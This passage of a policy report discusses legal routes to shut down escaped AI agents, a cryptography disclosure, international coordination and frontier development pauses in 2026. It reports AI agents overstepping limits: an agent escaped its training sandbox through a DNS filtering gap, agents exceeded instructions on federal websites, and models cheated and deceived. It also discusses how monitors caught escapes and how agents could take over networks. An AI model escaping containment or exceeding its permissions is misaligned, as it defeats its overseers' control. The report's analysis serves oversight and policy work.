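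Legal power matters when a host refuses, when the developer wants to continue, or when the copies are on private machines. No law makes these cases simple everywhere, and several of the available powers were written for other purposes.

| Place | Possible route | Speed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A restriction like the June order on Fable 5 | Same day | The order barred foreign nationals from using the model and did not tell Anthropic to switch it off |
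| United States | A court order or warrant | Hours to weeks | The government needs a legal claim or evidence of a crime |
| European Union | The AI Office restricts or recalls a model | The company normally has at least ten working days to respond, with an exception for urgency | Lawyers dispute whether the rules cover unreleased models |
| United Kingdom | Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Potentially the same day | Existing law must be inadequate, and the regulations lapse after seven days before Parliament unless both houses approve them |
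| China | Orders from central regulators, or temporary limits on regional networks approved by the State Council | Potentially the same day | Copies abroad are out of reach |

Britain's power is the broadest of these on paper, but ministers did not use it even for Covid, so officials would be trying it for the first time in a crisis. In the United States, a 1934 law lets the president shut down wire communications, but only in a war or under threat of one, so it is poorly suited to dealing with an AI agent running at three hosting companies.

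The June order worked within hours because Anthropic obeyed it. A developer that could check its users' nationality might have complied while keeping the model running for Americans. The order also concerned customers' access, so it is not a precedent for stopping a test or a training run inside a company.

The closest precedent for deleting copies of an escaped AI agent from other people's machines is from 2021. Hackers had used flaws in Microsoft's email software to leave malicious programs on computers running it, and a judge allowed the FBI to delete those programs from hundreds of machines without asking the owners first. The judge gave permission more than five weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws, and an escaped agent could do a great deal in that time. Prosecutors should therefore draft such a warrant in advance and find out which judge can hear them at night.

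Curi and colleagues reported that the Super Intelligence Force called its October demand for incident reports "not optional". A company that wants good relations with the White House may comply with a demand that has no clear legal basis. In an emergency, a company's lawyers would ask what law the demand rested on, and the government would lose time if it had no answer.

### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

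On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This was a real test of how a dangerous finding passes from a laboratory to the government and then to the public.

| Date | What happened | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "In recent months" | Researchers at both companies found weaknesses | The dates of discovery |
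| Soon afterwards | The companies "promptly" told the US government | How many days they took |
| 2 December | The government announced the discoveries and urged a faster move to newer cryptography | How long it had known |
| 5 December | The companies confirmed that the findings were theirs | Which algorithms are affected |
| First half of 2027 | Both companies expect to finish changing their own systems, critical ones earlier | When everyone else will finish |

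The companies did several things well. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026), they tested the models before release, reported what they found, consulted officials about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's newer standards, which rest on different mathematics.

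The official messages were less clear. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in a separate notice the same day, described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both could be right, because the NSA has to protect secrets for decades, and an enemy can store encrypted messages now and read them later. But a hospital's security manager who saw both notices would not know how urgently to act. In a faster emergency, the agencies would need to agree on one message before publishing anything.

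The public also can't judge how quickly the information got from the laboratory to government, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery. "Promptly" might mean a day or a month. The companies have a good reason to hide the methods and the names of the algorithms, since these could help an attacker. Keeping the dates secret is harder to justify, unless they would reveal which model made the discovery. The companies could at least tell an independent reviewer how many days passed between the discovery, the report and the warning.

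Repair is the slowest step. There are 210 days between the government's announcement and the end of June 2027, and that period covers only two companies with exceptional resources. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months, so others may find them too. If cryptographic skill reaches open models as quickly as hacking skill has, many organisations could still be using the old systems when outsiders learn to attack them. The unreleased models' head start over public ones gives these organisations some extra time.

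This was also an easier test than the two o'clock call, because the companies wanted to cooperate, nobody had to switch anything off, and security researchers have decades of experience reporting flaws privately. It supports Mehta's idea that a government can receive a dangerous finding and coordinate the response, but it doesn't show whether the same officials could stop an agent before morning.

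### Proposals for international action

The third hosting company is abroad, where the official has no authority. Gruetzemacher notes that to manage a major incident spread across borders, a nation would have to either cooperate with other countries or violate their sovereignty.

The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, surveyed experts for its *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the first phase, 55 leaders in AI, from countries including the United States, China and Russia, answered 22 questions. In the second, 335 futurists, diplomats and AI experts from 65 countries assessed 40 possible regulations and five models of global governance.

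The study is a useful catalogue because it covers many options, but it records opinions, and support for a regulation does not show that it would work. The Millennium Project's *Phase 2 AGI Governance Research* (2024) defines AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems. There is no agreed test for whether a system meets this definition, so an emergency agreement would do better to depend on events such as an AI's escape.

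In the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Jerome Glenn called for a special session of the UN General Assembly. The session would discuss an observatory to give early warnings, an international system for certifying AGI as secure, a framework convention, and a feasibility study for a UN agency. Glenn argues that fear of nuclear war led Cold War rivals to agree on limits, and that fear of an uncontrolled race to AGI should do the same. Of these proposals, the observatory is the most relevant to an emergency, and countries could set one up without agreeing on the rest.

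The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a largely Chinese group working with researchers from Cambridge and elsewhere, ranks the dangers of AI by how quickly people need to respond. It lists crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing present concerns. It calls for immediate containment of harms that are frequent and spread fast, and sustained monitoring of slower ones, such as effects on jobs and education. For harms that may be widespread and irreversible, it recommends tests and thresholds before deployment, with options for human takeover, rollback and shutdown. These last measures are close to what Western developers have promised, which gives the two sides something concrete to discuss.

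The same group assessed the readiness of 24 countries. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. Sharing information across borders and holding joint exercises were among the clearest gaps. The assessment used public information, so a country with a good secret plan would look unprepared. It also left out military AI, where governments would find cooperation hardest.

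Britain hopes to get an AI agreement through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control. The G20 includes the governments of nearly all the leading developers, so an agreement there could matter more than one among many countries without frontier models. However, G20 declarations aren't legally binding, and Britain has no dedicated AI law to offer as an example. *Business Quarter* reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come first.

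### Sovereignty, secrecy and slow negotiation

Governments will be reluctant to let foreigners decide when to close a data centre on their territory. The request might come from a rival trying to interrupt their research, and they might not be able to check the evidence in time. Mehta's banking model offers a partial answer, because international bodies agree on bank standards but each country's own regulator enforces them. Under a similar agreement for AI emergencies, each country would promise to investigate warnings itself within an hour and disconnect the agent if the evidence met an agreed standard, though it could still refuse. But hosting companies have little reason to keep an agent that is using stolen accounts, so governments may find it easier to cooperate on an escaped agent than on the pace of AI development.

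Secrecy causes trouble at home as well as abroad. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that lawmakers were criticising the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Officials have a fair reason to hide technical details, because a public list of every weakness and countermeasure would help attackers and perhaps an escaped agent. But that reason doesn't justify hiding who may order a shutdown, what evidence they need, how long the last exercise took, or who reviews the decision afterwards. Other countries need most of that information before they can coordinate with the plan.

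The objection about speed is the strongest. If G20 leaders agree on the Manchester Compact late in 2027, about a year will have passed since Burnham proposed it. At METR's latest rate, AI abilities would increase tenfold in that time. A UN convention could take much longer, since countries have to negotiate and then ratify it.

Governments can reach narrow agreements quickly. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Countries adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, and it took effect in October, six months after the explosion. Diplomats could work from guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. Countries also had little to give up, because the convention required them to warn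 others but didn't let anyone else intervene.

An equivalent for AI would require a government to warn others when an agent may have reached computers in their territory, and to keep someone available at all hours to receive such warnings. That would fit the part of the Manchester Compact on disclosing incidents. Diplomats could draft the treaty now so that it is ready if a serious accident makes governments more willing to sign. Even before there is a treaty, two governments can exchange telephone numbers and agree on how to authenticate calls, which would give the official someone to call about the third host.

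## Slowing development to gain time

Governments need months to agree on emergency plans, and companies have sometimes needed weeks to notice what their own agents were doing. If neither can speed up enough, developers can produce new abilities more slowly. This gives people more time for work that takes months, such as writing a rule or securing a data centre, but it doesn't help with an agent that has already escaped. At METR's latest rate, AI abilities grow tenfold in a year. If developers took twice as long over each doubling, abilities would grow about threefold in a year.

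In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that companies may need to slow down as AI does more of the research and monitoring becomes less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*).

The same month, Anthropic's chief executive made a longer case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that AI now speeds up its own development, and that more capable agents could have made the breach of Hugging Face a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

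Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous system fails. Today's models cheat, deceive and break into computer systems, so researchers can now study these failures. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the risk.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed down first, stopping work on its research model in July after the breach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reports a second reason from August: the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities, the top level in its framework, in its next model. OpenAI gives both reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and promises more secure research environments, wider monitoring of written reasoning and more alignment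 research. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that by 18 August the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety.

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI also described an escape on 20 September. An agent with a search task could not reach a search engine from its training sandbox, so it used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to contact a public chatbot. According to OpenAI, its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

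That is far faster than in July. The company also decided never to restart the training run involved. The run had already penalised this kind of escape, which evidently wasn't enough, so pausing and resuming it would have gained very little.

Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November, in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It will begin pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in January instead of November. The delay did not follow an incident, and the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The table compares these measures with OpenAI's.

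| Pause | Purpose | What carries on | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: frontier training | Better security, monitoring and alignment | Other model work | No |
| OpenAI, 25 September: training, testing and tool use by its latest models | Extra safeguards after the escape | ChatGPT and services for developers | No |
| OpenAI, 28 September: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Less unauthorised behaviour | Existing products | Yes, because a release is public |
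| Anthropic: pretraining, for at least six weeks | Better security for the weights, better alignment | Smaller-scale research | Only evaluators inside the company could |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Better filters against misuse | Existing products | Yes |
| Anthropic: capabilities research with each new frontier model, for 14 days | A first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves AI | Research with older models | Only from the company's own records |

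NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that, in its decision to delay Astra, OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against the risk that it would do something unauthorised. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing, and is moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety and security work.

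It is hard to prove from outside that a training run isn't happening. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong. One reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle on a fake pause. That may be true, but an employee can expose a broken promise only if the promise was precise, and "smaller-scale" research could mean many things.

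Amodei's answer is to have outside evaluators work inside the company. The six METR staff at Anthropic could compare the announcement with training schedules and computing use, which makes Anthropic's delay easier to verify than OpenAI's. Amodei likens the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The objection is right about enforcement, because METR could reveal that Anthropic had broken a promise but couldn't force it to comply.

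Karpf also notes that Amodei, despite his concern, did not delay Anthropic's stock market listing. It took place on 19 November and raised $81 billion. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay. Other news may have contributed, but investors don't seem to have expected the delay to be expensive.

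The companies left the end of each pause largely to their own judgement. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and Anthropic would end its pause once it was satisfied. A better condition would specify the safeguards and a test for each, such as the share of staged break-outs that the monitors catch, so that evaluators could check whether it had been met.

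### How a six-week delay gains two or three days

The AI Futures Project simulates AI progress, including how AI contributes to its own development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses this modelling to estimate how long Anthropic's measures would delay later milestones. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

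The estimate is small because research continues during the delay. The effect of a delay depends heavily on how much the postponed model would have sped up research, which a calculation much cruder than the project's model illustrates. If the next model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster, receiving it 42 days late would set research back by 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. If the model would make research 50% faster, the same delay would set it back by 21 days.

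Waiting periods do more, because they apply again with each new model.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The first row is Anthropic's experiment, continued throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. The second is the longer wait that Amodei wants in law. The figures are medians from wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Anthropic's commitment covers only models that advance the frontier, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If the company improved a model in many small steps and counted few of them as advancing the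 frontier, the wait would slow development less than the table suggests.

A longer wait would also give people more time to notice misbehaviour before a model contributes to the next one. OpenAI took 55 days to stop its tests and Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false police tip, so a 90-day wait would have covered both delays and a 14-day wait would have covered neither.

### Using the time inside one company

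A delay that barely changes when dangerous AI arrives can still make one company safer. Suppose Anthropic's engineers need ten weeks to finish a new protection for model weights, and a training run takes eight weeks to produce weights worth stealing. Starting the run immediately would leave those weights exposed for two weeks, while starting it six weeks later would mean the protection was ready four weeks before they existed.

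A hundred transferred staff working for six weeks also provide about 12 years of labour. They may need part of that time to learn an unfamiliar job, but they will still be there after the delay ends. Correcting a training process before a run is also less wasteful than discarding the run afterwards, as OpenAI had to in September. Lifland also sees the 14-day wait as useful practice for the company. A team that has been through one wait will know which tools staff secretly depend on and who asks for exceptions.

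Continued work inside the company reduces all these gains. Rojas quotes Amodei as admitting that smaller-scale research will let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. That research will also go into the next model, which could then differ more from its predecessor than it would have in November, so testers would need a wider safety margin.

Staff may also disagree about which work a pause covers. An engineer who uses a new model to fix the software that records training runs improves monitoring but also speeds up the next experiment. A company that wants to continue can call most such work safety work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recognises this difficulty in its preferred rule, a maximum level of risk enforced by outside auditors, who would have to work out which uses of AI were automating AI research.

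The project's example of such a rule is a limit of 1% existential risk a month. A company that stayed just within it would still create about 11% risk over a year. Nobody can yet measure that risk well enough to tell a company at 0.5% from one at 2%, and the project accepts that its preferred rule would need more preparation than the alternatives. In the meantime, Lifland favours a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, which would restrict the small experiments that Anthropic's delay does not.

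### Stopping short of general, autonomous systems

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants developers to stop before they reach AGI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A system with one or two of these qualities can still be very useful. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly capable in a narrow field, and a chatbot can discuss almost anything without acting on its own. Aguirre would have developers keep building such tools and would hold them strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three qualities.

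To slow development, Aguirre suggests limiting computing power to 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running one. The training limit is ten times the level at which California's incident law begins to apply. Computing power is easier to control than knowledge because frontier training needs huge numbers of specialised chips from a few manufacturers, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors can also count chips without having to decide whether a model is misaligned.

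But a fixed limit weakens as methods improve. Suppose developers learn each year to get the same ability from a third of the computing power. After two years, a run at the limit would produce a model that would take nine times as much computing power to train today. To keep the same cap on ability, regulators would have to cut the limit to about 10^26 operations, and universities or ordinary companies might by then be able to afford runs of that size. Developers would also have a strong reason to split a large run into pieces below the limit, so the rule would have to count related runs together.

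Limits on computing power also match Aguirre's aim only roughly. A model trained below the limit may still become a dangerous agent if someone gives it tools and lets it work unsupervised, so the proposal also needs the liability rules. A scientific model could exceed the limit without being general or autonomous. The limit still has an advantage as a way to gain time, because it can apply before a dangerous ability appears in a test.

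Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose enforcing a similar slowdown through an agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research while keeping current, safe uses of AI available. Because the parties don't trust each other, much of the proposal concerns verification.

### The case for continuing

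Amodei calls stopping development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because people would lose the benefits of AI. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a patient who dies during a long pause gains nothing from the safety research done in it. Amodei sells the technology, which is a reason to be cautious about his forecast. But even if it is only partly right, a delay of many years would lead to preventable deaths, though this is a much weaker objection to a six-week delay.

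Improve the News' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* describes another argument, that pausing research makes things more dangerous because people need hands-on experience with AI to learn to defend against its misuse. Defenders did need access to capable models to find flaws in their own software this year. But a pause on new frontier models would leave them the current ones, which they still have much to learn from. The argument is stronger against a ban that also covers existing models, and none of the proposals above would do that.

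Regulators can rarely act quickly once a system exists. If they could, the view given on the same page, that it is backwards to regulate what nobody has built yet, would be reasonable.

Kapoor and colleagues expect adoption to be slow. That is a good reason not to delay a medical product whose effects will spread gradually, but it has little bearing on models that break out of tests.

### Rivals who keep going

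A company that slows down alone may just fall behind its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) quotes Anthropic's earlier position that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing. Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are only a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

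RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explained why a company that fears AI might still refuse to stop. Suppose the company thinks the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it leads and 60% if a rival does. Stopping would then give the lead to a rival it considers more dangerous, whereas slowing down might only reduce its chance of leading. If the company has a 50% chance of leading at its current pace, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. If slower work raised the chance of a good outcome under its lead from 80% to 86%, slowing down would be worthwhile as long as its chance of leading stayed above about 38%.

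A company can reasonably give up some of its lead if it uses the time well. But every company can believe it is the careful one, and if they all do, they all keep going, each with a respectable argument.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a related criticism of Anthropic's strategy. Amodei wants the company near the front so that others copy its good practices, a "race to the top". But he concedes that trying to lead also encourages others to move faster, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. Practices do spread between companies, sometimes because recruits ask about them. It is hard to measure whether this benefit outweighs the extra speed, and Anthropic has an interest in believing that it does.

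China is the more difficult rival because US law doesn't bind it. Amodei wants to preserve the American lead through export controls on chips while seeking cooperation on safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That seems right for a delay of weeks or a few months. But Amodei hopes for an extra "year or two" and describes a lead of only 6 to 12 months, so export controls would have to slow Chinese developers as well, or China would have to agree to slow down.

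Lifland expects safety to take many years, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group aims to delay superintelligence until 2040.

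President Trump agreed with President Xi in September to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes". For now, any American slowdown therefore depends mostly on the companies, which say they want one. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* describes a letter, supported by OpenAI, from laboratory staff who want companies to be able to slow down before the need arises. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "collective action among frontier labs" combined with government measures.

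### The antitrust suit and the proposed exemption

Collective action among competitors can be illegal. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

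US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down alone, and may even follow a rival's public example, if it makes its own decision, so the subscribers have to show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone is not enough to support such a claim. The companies' pauses look like separate decisions because they differ in timing, scope and stated cause. But in his September essay, Amodei asks companies in democracies to coordinate limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and admits that some forms of this are "legally challenging".

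Two AI companies that promised each other a 60-day wait would have trouble defending the agreement on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, which the society defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected that defence because antitrust law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is dangerous.

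Amodei has therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that safety work need not wait for one. Each position makes sense for a different kind of work. Companies can usually warn each other about a flaw that let an agent escape, and they can do so without promising anything about their products. An agreement on when to train the next model is much riskier.

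POP RDI; RET;'s *dario, please!* (2026), a hostile blog post, describes the antitrust waiver as part of a plan for the leading companies to regulate themselves while the government restricts open models. It offers no evidence of such a plan, but companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could easily move on to discussing prices or ways to keep out newcomers. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

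Guidance would help with regulators, but it doesn't stop private plaintiffs, such as the customers who sued in September. If they win, antitrust law entitles them to three times their damages. A company's lawyers could therefore advise against an agreement even if the guidance is favorable.

The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A similar arrangement for AI could cover only waiting periods and security standards, with officials present at meetings, published minutes and an expiry date. It might not satisfy those who distrust the companies, but it would be much harder to use as cover for a cartel than a general exemption would be.

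A law that required every frontier developer to observe a waiting period would avoid most of the legal problem, because companies that obey the same statute haven't made an agreement with each other. It would also bind developers that don't want to wait. Amodei's proposed legislation includes such a rule and would let an agency lengthen the period. Until Congress passes a similar law, a company that wants to slow down has good legal reasons to do so alone, even though the benefit is greatest when its rivals slow down too.
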